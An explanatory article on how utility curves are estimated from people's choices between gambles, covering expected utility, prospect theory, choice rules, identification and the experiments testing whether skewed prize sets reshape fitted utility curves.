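# Can utility functions be recovered from choices when the context changes the answer?

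## How a utility curve is estimated from choices

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person appears to choose the options with higher numbers. Economists and psychologists estimate these functions by asking people to choose, usually between gambles for money, and then fitting a curve to the answers. Machine-learning researchers similarly infer a reward function, their counterpart of a utility function, from what people do or from which of two outputs they prefer. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, list financial decisions, recommendation systems and large language models as applications of learning from such comparisons.

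Estimating a utility curve from choices assumes that a person's preferences stay the same while the questions vary. In practice, the fitted curve often changes with the questions, their format, or the subset of answers used to fit it. When it does, the person's preferences may have changed, the person may have made errors, or the researcher may have fitted the wrong model. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the estimation works when nothing goes wrong.

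### Expected utility

Utility curves are estimated from revealed preferences. Someone who picks A when B was on offer reveals that she considers A at least as good as B, but not necessarily better, since she may have been indifferent. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference as choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed him, and the dominant view now seems to be that a preference is a psychological ranking. The difference matters here because on Samuelson's definition nobody can choose by mistake.

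Choices between sure sums show how a person ranks them, but not how far apart their utilities are. A person who prefers £100 to £40, and £40 to nothing, might value £40 almost as much as £100 or only slightly more than nothing. Choices between gambles show which. Under expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized in the 1940s, a gamble's utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Chen and Liu note that a person chooses this way exactly when her preferences meet four conditions: she can compare any two gambles, her ranking contains no cycles, it has no sudden jumps, and mixing two gambles with the same third one does not reverse their order.

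Utility values are partly arbitrary. Adding 10 to every utility raises every gamble's expected utility by 10, because probabilities sum to one, and doubling every utility doubles every expected utility. Neither change affects how the gambles rank. Choices therefore determine the function only up to its scale and starting point, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The researcher can set two values freely, say 0 for nothing and 1 for the largest prize, but must estimate the shape of the curve between them from the choices.

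Suppose a person finds £40 for sure exactly as good as a 50% chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. The £40 is her certainty equivalent for that gamble. With the utility of nothing set at 0, the theory requires

u(40) = 0.5 × u(100).

This locates one point: £40 sits halfway up the scale. To get a whole curve from one point the researcher has to assume a shape, very often the power function u(x) = x^α. Then

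40^α = 0.5 × 100^α, so 0.4^α = 0.5, and α = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76.

An α below 1 means that each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so the person is risk averse. She would accept any sure sum above £40 in place of a gamble that pays £50 on average. Much of the estimated curve comes from the assumed formula rather than from her choices. The formula implies, for instance, that she values a 50% chance of £1,000 at exactly £400, though nobody asked her about that gamble.

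### Prospect theory

People tend to choose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but they also tend to choose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Stewart, Reimers and Harris (2015), in *On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, use this pair of choices to explain the common ratio effect, which they trace to Maurice Allais. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four, which should not change people's preference under expected utility. Taking the sure sum requires u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). Taking the 20% chance requires 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utility curve can fit both choices.

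Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, dealt with the problem by letting probabilities bend as well as money. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, then gave the theory the form that most later studies fit. In it, people value gains and losses from a reference point, typically what they have now, and not their total wealth. The value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

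The factor λ is loss aversion: with equal exponents, a loss counts for λ times as much as a gain of the same size. A probability weighting function turns each stated probability into the weight it gets in the decision:

w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c).

When c = 1, the weight equals the probability. At the values below 1 that people typically show, the function raises small probabilities and lowers moderate and large ones. A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x). For gambles with several prizes, the 1992 version applies w to cumulative probabilities (the chance of winning at least a given amount) and uses the differences between successive results as the prizes' weights. This prevents the model from ranking a gamble above one that is plainly better.

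Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared each gamble with a series of sure sums. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the median c was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The uneven weighting is visible in the raw answers, where the median certainty equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and only $78 for a 95% chance.

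These medians reproduce the common ratio effect. In both pairs of gambles, moving from 3,000 to 4,000 reduces the probability of winning by a fifth. But the weight falls by nearly two fifths in the first pair, from w(1) = 1 to w(0.8) ≈ 0.61, and by only about a tenth in the second, from w(0.25) = 0.29 to w(0.2) = 0.26. Since v(3,000) is about 78% of v(4,000), the predicted choice is the smaller prize when it is certain and the larger prize when both are unlikely. This describes the choices more than it explains them because, as Stewart and colleagues point out, the weighting function's designers chose its shape to fit choices like these.

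Weighting also changes the α estimated from other answers. If the person who is indifferent between £40 and a 50% chance of £100 weights probabilities with c = 0.61, the 50% counts as 0.42, and her α comes out at about 0.95 instead of 0.76. Probability weighting then explains most of the caution that was previously explained by her utility of money.

### Choice rules

Neither theory, as it stands, allows a person to give different answers to the same question, but people often do. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott tabulated results from eight papers in which people were offered the same pairs of gambles more than once. They reversed their choices in roughly 10 to 30% of cases. The inconsistency follows a pattern, as a 1951 experiment reproduced in Stott's paper shows. Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered a participant a bet with a one-in-three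 chance of winning a prize and a loss of 5 cents otherwise. The participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between those amounts, the share of acceptances rose smoothly with the prize.

A choice rule builds this into the model by turning the values of two options into the probability of choosing each. Write the safer gamble as a chance q of winning y, and the riskier one as a smaller chance p of winning a larger prize x. The form associated with the psychologist Duncan Luce is

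P(safe) = (q·u(y))^γ / [(q·u(y))^γ + (p·u(x))^γ].

The exponent γ sets how strictly choices follow expected utility. At 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. At 1, the choice probabilities are proportional to the expected utilities. At high values, the person nearly always chooses the option with the higher expected utility, even when the difference is small. Stewart and colleagues add a factor to this rule to account for a general preference for safe or risky options.

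Suppose a person with α = 0.8 and γ = 2 chooses between an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. The utilities are 100^0.8 ≈ 39.8 and 500^0.8 ≈ 144.3, so the expected utilities are about 31.8 and 28.9. Their squares are about 1,014 and 833, so the model predicts that the person takes the safer gamble about 1,014 / (1,014 + 833) ≈ 55% of the time, even though the riskier one pays more on average (£100 against £80).

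Other rules make different predictions from the same utilities. Under a constant-error rule, the person makes mistakes at a fixed rate, say 10%, however large the advantage of the better option, and so would take the safe gamble 90% of the time here. Logit and probit rules use the difference between the two expected utilities, while Luce's rule uses their ratio. If both prizes are multiplied by ten, a difference-based rule predicts much more consistent choices, while Luce's rule with a power curve predicts no change.

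Stott fitted all 256 combinations of eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four choice rules to people's answers to 90 pairs of gambles. The best combination was a power value function, a one-parameter weighting function by the economist Drazen Prelec and a logit choice rule. But the best form for any one component depended on the forms assumed for the others. So the estimated utility curve can change with the choice rule, which is an assumption about the error in people's choices.

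### Maximum likelihood and its limits

Given a choice rule, each set of parameter values implies a probability for the answers a person gave. Maximum likelihood picks the set that makes this probability largest. Suppose someone faces the £100 and £500 gambles ten times and takes the safe one seven times, and hold γ at 2. With α = 0.8, the probability of that sequence of answers is 0.55^7 × 0.45^3, or about 1.4 in 1,000. It is 0.3 in 1,000 with α = 1, 2.2 with α = 0.6, and 1.5 with α = 0.4, so the estimate is close to 0.6.

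A question set is all the choices a researcher gives a person, and a menu is the options available in one choice. A real question set may hold a hundred or more different menus. The computer multiplies the probabilities across all of them as it searches for the best parameters. The curve does not need a formula. Stewart and colleagues set the utility of £500 at 1 and let the fit adjust the height of the curve at each of the other prizes. Chen and Liu require only that the curve rises, that it bends as a risk-averse person's would, and that it never gets too steep. These requirements still restrict the result. For someone who enjoys risk, the closest their method could get is a straight line.

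The ten answers above cannot determine both α and γ. An α of 0.33 with γ = 1 and an α of 0.73 with γ = 4 both predict 70% safe choices, so even ten thousand repetitions of the question would not separate them. A choice between a 90% chance of £50 and a 30% chance of £500 would, because the low-α pair predicts about 58% safe choices and the high-α pair about 9%. Parameters are identified if unlimited data would leave only one set of values that fits. Sometimes no number of new questions can achieve this. Chen and Liu observe that, under the logit rule, choices cannot separate the utility function from the scale of the error, because doubling both leaves every choice probability unchanged. Fixing the scale by convention solves this problem. A more serious problem arises in machine learning, where quite different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

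Identification concerns whether parameters could be recovered from unlimited data, but a study has limited data. Researchers therefore run a parameter recovery test, in which they simulate choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and check whether the fit returns the original parameters. For a utility model with seven parameters, *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an overall correlation of 0.63 between the true and refitted values, with some parameters recovered better than others. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), the fit recovered the parameter of main interest but estimated the chooser's utilities and beliefs only imprecisely at realistic sample sizes. The proposed remedy was to add gambles with stated probabilities, at least as many as there are utilities to estimate and different enough to determine each utility.

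The simulated chooser in such a test obeys the fitted model by construction, but real people may not. Misspecification means fitting a model whose form differs from the process that produced the choices, and it can badly distort the estimates even when the choices contain no noise. For example, suppose we fit expected utility with a power curve to Tversky and Kahneman's median answers. Valuing a 5% chance of $100 at $14 gives an α of about 1.5, which implies risk seeking, while valuing a 95% chance at $78 gives about 0.2, which implies extreme caution. Tversky and Kahneman were wary of their own formulas for a related reason. They wrote that assuming a particular shape confounds the test of the theory with a test of the shape, and they put more weight on the qualitative pattern of the answers than on the estimates.

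### When recovery is certain

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, consider an ideal case in which these problems don't arise. An experimenter asks one person more and more questions, each a choice between two options, and looks for preferences that fit every answer. Total indifference would fit any answers, since an indifferent person may pick either option, so the theorem admits only preferences without patches of indifference. Whenever the person ranks one option at least as high as another, there must be a pair of options very close to those two that the person ranks strictly. The set of admissible preferences must also be closed, which prevents a sequence of them from approaching total indifference as the questions accumulate.

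The questions must also include options arbitrarily close to every possible option, and every pair of options the experimenter uses must eventually come up. If the person chooses consistently under these conditions, any admissible preferences that fit all her answers so far converge on her true preferences as the question set grows. Expected utility preferences are admissible, except for indifference between all gambles. As long as the person follows expected utility theory, the experimenter does not need to cover the full range of probabilities, because the theory extends what the experimenter learns about one region to all the others.

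A companion theorem allows for errors. The experimenter draws the questions at random and selects the admissible preferences that contradict the fewest answers. These converge to the person's true preferences as long as, on each question, she is more likely than not to choose the option she prefers. The experimenter does not need to know how often she errs or on which questions, so the result does not depend on a choice rule like Luce's or logit. But the theorem no longer applies if some way of asking leads her to choose against her own preference more than half the time.

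Recovering a person's preferences is not quite the same as recovering a utility function, since many functions describe the same preferences. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that dividing a correct utility function by ever larger numbers and adding a constant produces a sequence of functions that all describe the person's choices perfectly. Yet the sequence flattens into a horizontal line, which describes someone indifferent between all options. They prove that, for the standard theories, the curve does converge to the correct one once the preferences converge, provided that the prizes are money, more money is better, and the ends of the curve are fixed at 0 and 1.

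### What "recovered" can mean

All these results assume that people have true preferences, which don't change during the questioning. Even under this assumption, a researcher who reports having recovered a utility function may mean that it fits the answers given, that it predicts answers to new questions, or that it represents what the person wants.

Fit is the easiest of these to achieve. Chambers and colleagues note that, in many settings, a researcher who rules out patches of indifference but does not also require the set of preferences to be closed can fit any finite set of answers perfectly, including the errors. Prediction is harder, and how much harder depends on the new questions. A curve that predicts further choices between gambles for £10 to £500 may do badly on choices about insurance, or on the same gambles presented in another format.

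Saying that a utility curve shows what a person wants is a further claim. According to Quiggin's *Expected utility* (2002), Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, warned in 1954 against confusing the utility that governs gambles with the older notion of utility in riskless situations. Scholars still dispute whether the utility that governs gambles can be used to judge people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that a person could satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still have desires quite unlike the utility function derived from her choices. They hold, however, that the best explanation of such choices is usually that the function has captured her desires. Stewart and colleagues fit utility functions only to describe choices, and do not suppose that people have such functions in their heads.

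A utility curve can fit a person's choices and predict new ones perfectly, yet still misstate their attitude to risk. *Outside options and risk attitude* (2025) studies people who have something to fall back on if a gamble turns out badly. The fallback makes them choose as if they minded risk less than they do, but their choices can still obey expected utility exactly. A researcher can infer that the person is at least as cautious as the "effective" curve estimated from these choices implies, but can't infer anything about the fallback.

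## Skewed sets of prizes that seem to change people's utility

The methods described so far assume that a person has a utility curve for the researcher to find. Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, proposed that people have no such curve. In their theory, a person compares a sum of money with a few other sums that come to mind, and its value is its rank among them. Different sums come to mind in different situations, so the same sum can have a different value in each.

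If this is right, researchers can change the utility curve they find by changing the prizes they ask about. In 2015 Neil Stewart and two other psychologists reported doing so. In 2019 a larger team that included Stewart reproduced the result many times, but concluded that it probably came from the model they had fitted to people's choices rather than from the people themselves.

### Value as rank

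Stewart (2009), in *Decision by Sampling*, gives the example of a £12 gain. Suppose that £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82 come to mind. The £12 is better than two of these and worse than three, so its subjective value is 2/5. In general,

s(x) = (number of sampled amounts that x beats) / (number of sampled amounts).

In this theory, it matters that £12 is more than £5, but not how much more. Stewart bases this on psychophysics, the study of how people perceive magnitudes, which has found that people are good at telling which of two stimuli is larger but poor at estimating the size of either. The theory treats probabilities and delays the same way, so the value of a 40% chance of winning depends on its rank among the probabilities that come to mind.

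Part of the sample comes from the situation at hand and the rest from long-term memory. On this theory, long-term memory explains the usual shape of utility curves. Stewart, Chater and Brown used about 320,000 payments into current accounts at a large UK bank as a rough stand-in for the gains people remember. Small payments far outnumbered large ones. Raising a prize from £100 to £200 therefore moves it past many remembered payments, while raising it from £900 to £1,000 moves it past only a few. A plot of rank against amount rises steeply and then levels off, like the utility curve of a risk-averse person.

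Stewart found that a power curve with an exponent of 0.47 described these ranks. Earlier researchers had obtained exponents between 0.43 and 0.54 by other methods, such as asking people how much money would make them twice as happy. But the match depends on which payments are included, and the exponent fell to 0.11 when the largest ones were added. Stewart attributed the drop to the assumption that people sample their memories at random, since someone considering the price of a house probably thinks of other large sums, not the price of coffee.

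The theory also offers an explanation for probability weighting. Words like "never" and "always" are much more common in English than words for middling chances. Ranks computed from these frequencies rise steeply near 0 and 1 and slowly in between, so word counts alone produce a curve much like the weighting function in prospect theory. Stewart and a colleague also built a model of how a person might use this method to choose between gambles, counting favourable comparisons until one gamble is far enough ahead. The model predicted the majority's preference in all 16 choices they took from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, with no parameters adjusted to fit the data.

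A fixed utility curve could also have produced those choices. The two accounts differ on whether recent experience affects choices. In an experiment that Stewart and colleagues cite, people chose between a 30% chance of 100 points and a 40% chance of 75 points after seeing other gambles. Some had seen amounts spread from 25 to 150 points and probabilities packed between 30% and 40%. This made the two amounts adjacent in rank but put the two probabilities at opposite ends of the ranking, and these people preferred the 40% chance of 75 points. Others had seen amounts packed between 75 and 100 points and probabilities spread from 10% to 60%, and they preferred the 30% chance of 100 points.

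The same reasoning applies to a whole utility curve. The table shows three sets of six prizes and the value each prize would have if a person compared it only with the other five.

| Value by rank | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly small prizes | £10 | £20 | £50 | £100 | £200 | £500 |
| Evenly spaced prizes | £0 | £100 | £200 | £300 | £400 | £500 |
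| Mostly large prizes | £10 | £310 | £410 | £460 | £490 | £500 |

When most prizes are small, £200 is larger than four of the other five, so its value is 0.8. When the prizes are evenly spaced, it is larger than only two, so its value is 0.4. Plotted against pounds, the values form a concave curve for the mostly small prizes, which implies risk aversion. They form a straight line for the evenly spaced prizes and a convex curve for the mostly large prizes, which implies risk seeking. The theory allows £310 to be worth less to one group (0.2) than £200 is to another (0.8). Real curves should differ less, because people also compare the prizes with everyday sums they remember, most of which are small. Stewart and colleagues therefore predicted only that mostly small prizes would produce a more concave curve than the other sets.

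### The 2015 experiments

In their first experiment, Stewart and colleagues gave 41 psychology students at the University of Warwick either the mostly small or the mostly large prizes. They combined the six prizes with five probabilities, from 20% to 100%, to make 30 gambles that paid either one prize or nothing. They paired the gambles so that one always offered the better chance and the other the bigger prize. Ten pairs of probabilities and 15 pairs of prizes gave 150 choices. In another 30 choices, one gamble was plainly worse than the other, and the researchers dropped four students who picked it more than 10% of the time. Each student played two of the chosen gambles for real, at an exchange rate that capped winnings at £5.

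The researchers fitted expected utility with Luce's choice rule to each group's answers, without assuming a formula for the utility curve. They also let the exponent γ and the general preference for safe gambles differ between the groups.

The fitted utility curve was concave for the students who saw mostly small prizes and convex for those who saw mostly large ones. The fitted utility of £200 in one group was higher than that of £310 in the other, and the difference was statistically significant. No single utility curve can produce this if people prefer more money to less.

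Two further experiments replaced the mostly large prizes with evenly spaced ones, so that £100 and £200 appeared in both sets. Among 56 students, the evenly spaced prizes produced a nearly straight line and the mostly small prizes a concave curve, with higher utilities for £100 and £200. This experiment no longer showed a list of the prizes on screen, because a reviewer suspected that the list was causing the effect. An online experiment with 124 people and hypothetical prizes gave similar curves. The difference in overall curvature fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), but £100 and £200 again had clearly higher utilities in the group with mostly small prizes. Throughout the series, the effect was as large in the first half of a session as in the second.

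The probability weighting function shifted in the same way. Everyone saw the same prizes, from £100 to £500 in steps of £100, but the probabilities differed between groups. In the more extreme version, with 36 students, one group saw 1, 2, 5, 10, 50 and 99% and the other saw 1, 50, 90, 95, 98 and 99%. The fitted weight for a 50% chance was much higher in the first group, where 50% was higher than four of the other five probabilities, than in the second, where it was higher than only one. A milder version with 35 students found higher weights for 30% and 70% when most of the probabilities were low, although the difference in overall curvature was not significant. Three experiments on delayed payments found similar shifts in the utility of money and in how steeply people discounted future sums.

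Stewart and colleagues concluded that no stable mapping exists from amounts, probabilities or delays to their subjective values. The gap between their groups was about as large as the usual differences between individuals. They also thought that the choice of gambles might have shaped the curves found in earlier research. In 1999 Richard Gonzalez and George Wu had estimated utility and weighting functions from gambles with more small prizes than large ones, and more extreme probabilities than moderate ones. Ranks within those gambles predict roughly the curves that Gonzalez and Wu found. Researchers take more measurements where they expect a curve to change quickly, and if subjective value is rank, the extra measurements make the curve steeper there.

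The paper did not settle whether people have an underlying utility function. They may have none, with valuations that look stable only because the sums they meet in daily life stay much the same, or they may have one that the experiments distorted. Stewart and colleagues called this an empirical question, but thought the mapping from money to value must be quite malleable in either case.

### The effect where the theory predicts none

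Seven economists and psychologists, including Stewart, wrote *Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes* (Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, 2019). Some of them had been studying the 2015 result independently before they began working together. They called their work a quasi-adversarial collaboration because they had different stakes in the competing theories but had not agreed on a joint plan before starting.

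They first reanalysed the original data and found two small mistakes. The analysis of the first experiment had left out 30 of the 150 questions, and the more extreme probability experiment had kept four participants who should have been excluded. Correcting these did not change the conclusions. They then repeated the experiments eight times, with students and online workers and with real and hypothetical payments. In seven of the eight, the set with mostly small prizes or probabilities again produced the more concave curve.

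In six more experiments, each person answered questions from two differently skewed sets. In two of these experiments, a cue showed which set a question came from. The first used videos of a young British woman offering the gambles from one set and an older North American man offering those from the other. The second presented one set as gambles for holidays and the other as gambles for mobile phones. According to decision by sampling, a person who kept the two sets apart in memory could value the same sum differently depending on the cue.

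In the remaining four experiments, participants saw the sets of questions mixed together and could not tell them apart, so decision by sampling predicts that each participant would have a single value for £200. The researchers then sorted the answers by the set each question had come from and fitted a curve to each set. If ranks had caused the original effect, the curves should have been the same, but they differed in much the same way as before.

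To measure the effect, Alempaki and colleagues pooled all 19 experiments (14 new and five original), with 1,880 participants. They compared the fitted utility of £200 between the two sets, on a scale where £500 has a utility of 1. If the sets had no suitable prize in common, they compared £200 in one set with £310 in the other, which if anything understates the effect. For the probability experiments, they compared the weights of a probability that appeared in both sets. The overall difference was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.22).

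| Design | Difference in fitted utility or weight | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate groups, one set each | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.24 |
| Same people, both sets, with a cue | 0.14 | −0.03 to 0.32 |
| Same people, both sets, no cue | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

Decision by sampling predicts a difference of 0 where the table shows 0.13, so most of the effect probably has another cause. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out any effect of ranks, which could still explain some of the 0.19 difference found between separate groups. But the experiments without a cue pose a problem for treating a fitted curve as a person's utility function, because the same person appears to have two at once, depending on which of her answers the researcher includes in the fit.

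### Identical questions, different curves

Some questions appeared in both sets, so the researchers could compare people's choices without fitting a model. In the experiments that compared the mostly small prizes with evenly spaced prizes of £100 to £500, one shared question offered a choice between an 80% chance of £100 and a 20% chance of £500. £100 is larger than three of the other five prizes in the mostly small set, but it is the smallest prize in the evenly spaced set. Decision by sampling therefore predicts that people who saw mostly small prizes would choose the safer gamble more often.

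Alempaki and colleagues made 20 such comparisons, each with at least 300 people per group. The odds of choosing the safer gamble were 0.90 times as high among people who saw mostly small prizes as among those who saw evenly spaced prizes (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.97). If 50% of the people with evenly spaced prizes chose the safer gamble, about 47% of those with mostly small prizes would do so. The difference is small and in the opposite direction to the prediction.

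It may seem odd that £100 can have a higher fitted utility in a group that chose it no more often. The reason is that the fit doesn't use those choices alone. Suppose that 75% of both groups prefer the 80% chance of £100 to the 20% chance of £500, which makes the odds three to one. Leaving aside any general preference for safe gambles, Luce's rule then requires

(4 × u(100))^γ = 3, with u(500) = 1.

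The utility of £100 is 0.75 if γ is 1, but only 0.43 if γ is 2. The fit estimates γ from all of a group's answers, and most of the questions appeared in only one of the sets. Two groups can therefore answer a question identically and still be assigned different utilities for its prizes.

### Simulated people with one fixed curve

Alempaki and colleagues simulated 200 agents with the same utility function, u(x) = x^0.9, to see whether the fitting could produce the whole effect. For each question, the computer calculated the expected utilities of the two gambles, added a random error to the difference, and chose the gamble that the result favoured. For example, an 80% chance of £100 has an expected utility of about 50.5, and a 20% chance of £500 has one of about 53.7, so an agent takes the £500 gamble unless the error favours the £100 gamble by more than 3.2.

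The researchers ran the simulation with two kinds of error. One kind came from the same distribution for every question in a set. The other tended to be larger when a menu's payoffs covered a wider range, so that a choice involving £500 had larger errors than one between £10 and £20. Both are common assumptions in studies of real choices, and earlier researchers had found that expected utility fits people's choices much better when error sizes can vary between questions.

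They then fitted the 2015 model to the simulated choices. When the errors were constant, the curves from both question sets were close to the true one. When the errors grew with the range of payoffs, the two curves differed, and the set with mostly small prizes gave the more concave curve, as it had with real people. The pattern was the same for agents with exponents of 0.8 and 1.0. None of these agents had any memory of earlier prizes, and their utility function never changed.

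The fitted model was slightly wrong even for the constant errors, because those errors act on the difference between expected utilities, while Luce's rule uses the ratio. So whether an incorrect choice rule noticeably distorts the curve depends on how the rule is wrong and on the questions asked.

Another simulation produced the effect without such errors. Its agents had an exponent of 0.5 and were made a little more likely to choose the safe gamble when both prizes were above £100 and exactly £100 apart. Only the evenly spaced set has such pairs: £200 and £300, £300 and £400, and £400 and £500. The fit recovered the true curve from either set without this adjustment, but with it the curve from the evenly spaced prizes became almost straight, so the extra caution made the agents look less risk averse. This happens because the fitted model can treat the caution as a general preference for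 safe gambles that applies to every question. The fit then has to lower the utilities of the smaller prizes to match the agents' choices on the questions where they had not become more cautious.

Alempaki and colleagues claimed only that misspecification is a plausible explanation. Neither simulation shows that real people make these particular errors. The other findings strengthen the case for this explanation, since the effect persisted where ranks could not have caused it and the raw choices showed no sign of the predicted pattern. If the explanation is correct, the right model would give the same curve from both sets. But they warned that the right model may be hard to find, in which case fitted curves will keep changing with the questions even if people's preferences don't.

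### A test with a training phase

The comparison of identical questions may be weak because some of the shared questions came early in the session, and decision by sampling predicts that earlier prizes matter only once people have seen them. This problem matters little if the original effect was already as large in the first half of a session, but a direct test would need to show people the skewed prizes first.

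Forsgren, Frimanson and Juslin (2025) ran such a test in *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model*, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They also wanted to separate rank from range, which many earlier experiments had changed together. In one of those experiments, people saw prices of either £0.74 and £1.07 or £0.19 and £3.80 before choosing between a 55% chance of £0.50 and a 15% chance of £1.50. The first pair of prices falls between the two prizes, which separates them in rank. But £1.50 is also well above the first pair's range and towards the middle of the second's. The experiment with points described earlier has the same problem, because the packed amounts and probabilities also covered a narrower range. Range has effects of its own, including on estimates of loss aversion.

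Forsgren and colleagues gave people 60 training choices with either mostly low or mostly high amounts, all between about $1 and $5. Everyone then faced the same six test choices, with no break after the training. A typical choice in the study was between a 60% chance of $4.00 and a 77% chance of $3.20. After each test choice, participants rated how strongly they preferred the option they had taken. Whether training with low amounts should favour the riskier or the safer option depends on where the test prizes rank among those amounts. For these test choices, the researchers' simulation of decision by sampling predicted that people would choose the riskier option more often after training with low amounts.

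The participants worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of 1,020 recruits, the analysis included 728 whose self-reported experience matched their group: 300 newcomers with fewer than 50 completed jobs and 428 veterans with more than 5,000. Some participants saw the options presented as gambles, while others saw them presented as jobs on the site. For jobs, the probability of winning became the approval rate, the share of completed work that the client accepted and paid for.

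Training made almost no difference. People took the riskier option 45.2% of the time after mostly low amounts and 44.2% after mostly high ones. The data were about 12 times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one, with Bayes factors of 0.082 for choices and 0.079 for strength of preference. These figures are evidence against an effect, whereas a non-significant result alone could have meant that the study was too small.

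Newcomers took the riskier option less than 30% of the time when the options were described as gambles and about 60% of the time when they were described as jobs. Veterans took it 39 to 46% of the time for gambles and 45 to 50% for jobs, depending on the training. The Bayes factor for an effect of the description was above 287,000.

The newcomers may have valued money the same way in both cases but judged the odds differently. The instructions said that the approval rates reflected only unpredictable rejections, so workers could treat them as probabilities. But in real life, workers can improve their odds by doing a job carefully or disputing a rejection. Forsgren and colleagues suggest that the newcomers may have believed they had this control, in which case a stated 60% felt like more than 60%. Veterans may have learned that some rejections are beyond their control. If so, a researcher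 who fitted a utility curve using the stated probabilities would mistake the newcomers' higher estimate of the odds for a greater tolerance of risk when it comes with a job.

### What is left of decision by sampling

A reviewer defended the theory by suggesting that the prizes in the test questions may have displaced the training prizes from memory, so that only the first test choice could have shown an effect. Forsgren and colleagues could not check this because they had not recorded the order of the test questions, but they replied that an effect so easily erased would rarely matter in everyday life. Alempaki and colleagues' results also count against this defence. Their experiments scattered the shared questions among the others, so people kept seeing prizes from the skewed set right up to each shared question, yet the predicted difference did not appear in the raw choices.

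People may instead judge amounts by their rank only among amounts from long-term memory. Sixty training choices would then change nothing, while the word "job" might bring a different set of sums to mind. This explanation is consistent with the idea that values come from experience, but not with the prediction that researchers can reshape them within a session. As Forsgren and colleagues point out, it also doesn't explain why the description mattered most to newcomers, who had the fewest memories of such jobs.

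The authors limited their conclusion to choices between two options and asked independent laboratories to repeat the test. Their follow-up, *Preceding Options Affect Subsequent Listwise but Not Pairwise Choice, Even for Experts* (2025), again found that earlier options had no effect on choices between two options, but it did find an effect when people chose from a list. According to Stewart (2026), in *Discussion and Opposition*, people who had trained on higher values were more likely to pick options with larger values from a vertical list. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people with relevant expertise, such as municipal accountants.

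If earlier options had changed how much people valued an amount, the change should have appeared in both formats. In his doctoral thesis, *Subjective value and preference*, Forsgren (2026) suggests that earlier options instead affect how people interpret numbers. Stewart examined the thesis in June 2026, and in his summary he describes the dependence on format as a direct challenge to decision by sampling.

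In the thesis, Forsgren also questions the broader idea that people construct their preferences on the spot. People's choices among everyday things, such as sweets and political parties, almost always satisfied strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, someone who usually picks A over B and B over C must pick A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. Clear violations appeared only with gambles designed to be hard to choose between. Forsgren takes this as a sign that people often know what they like, though their choices are noisy. These results are weaker evidence against decision by sampling than the training experiments are, because a person who ranked sums of money against an unchanging set of memories would also choose consistently among them.

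## Different parts of one question set, different utility curves

Alempaki and colleagues suspected that the fitted model explained why one person's answers could produce two utility curves. A hypothetical person with known preferences illustrates how this can happen even if she makes no errors.

### One person, three exponents

Suppose a woman values money linearly, so £100 is worth twice as much to her as £50. She weights probabilities as prospect theory describes, using the curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains. A 10% chance gets a weight of 0.186, a 50% chance 0.421 and a 90% chance 0.712. She makes no mistakes and never changes her mind. Her certainty equivalents for these chances of winning £100 are therefore £18.60, £42.10 and £71.20.

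A researcher who assumes expected utility with the power curve u(x) = x^α looks for the exponent that explains each answer. If C is her certainty equivalent for a chance p of £100, then

C^α = p × 100^α, so α = ln p / ln(C/100).

Each row of the table fits α to one of her answers and then uses it to predict all three.

| Answer used | Fitted α | Predicted value of 10% chance | Predicted value of 50% chance | Predicted value of 90% chance |
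| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance: £18.60 | 1.37 | £18.60 | £60.30 | £92.60 |
| 50% chance: £42.10 | 0.80 | £5.60 | £42.10 | £87.70 |
| 90% chance: £71.20 | 0.31 | £0.06 | £10.70 | £71.20 |

The same woman looks risk-seeking on the first question, mildly cautious on the second and extremely cautious on the third. The exponent α from the third question implies that she would sell a 10% chance of £100 for six pence, but she wants £18.60. Her true α is 1. The fitted model omits probability weighting, which distorts its estimates of α.

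Fitting several answers at once only averages the different values of α they imply. A least-squares fit to her answers on the 10% and 50% chances gives an α of about 0.94, close to risk neutrality. A fit to the 50% and 90% chances gives about 0.70, even though both fits use the same answer to the 50% question. Asking her each question many more times would not bring the estimates closer together.

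Stewart, Canic and Mullett (2019), in *On the futility of estimating utility functions*, treat this as a general problem. Researchers still measure risk aversion with expected utility and related models such as prospect theory, although they have long known that people's choices depart systematically from these models. The paper reports that the resulting bias depends on the question set. Estimates of risk aversion varied greatly between sets although true risk aversion did not differ. The parameters did not generalize at all from one set to another, even when the sets were random draws from a single master set.

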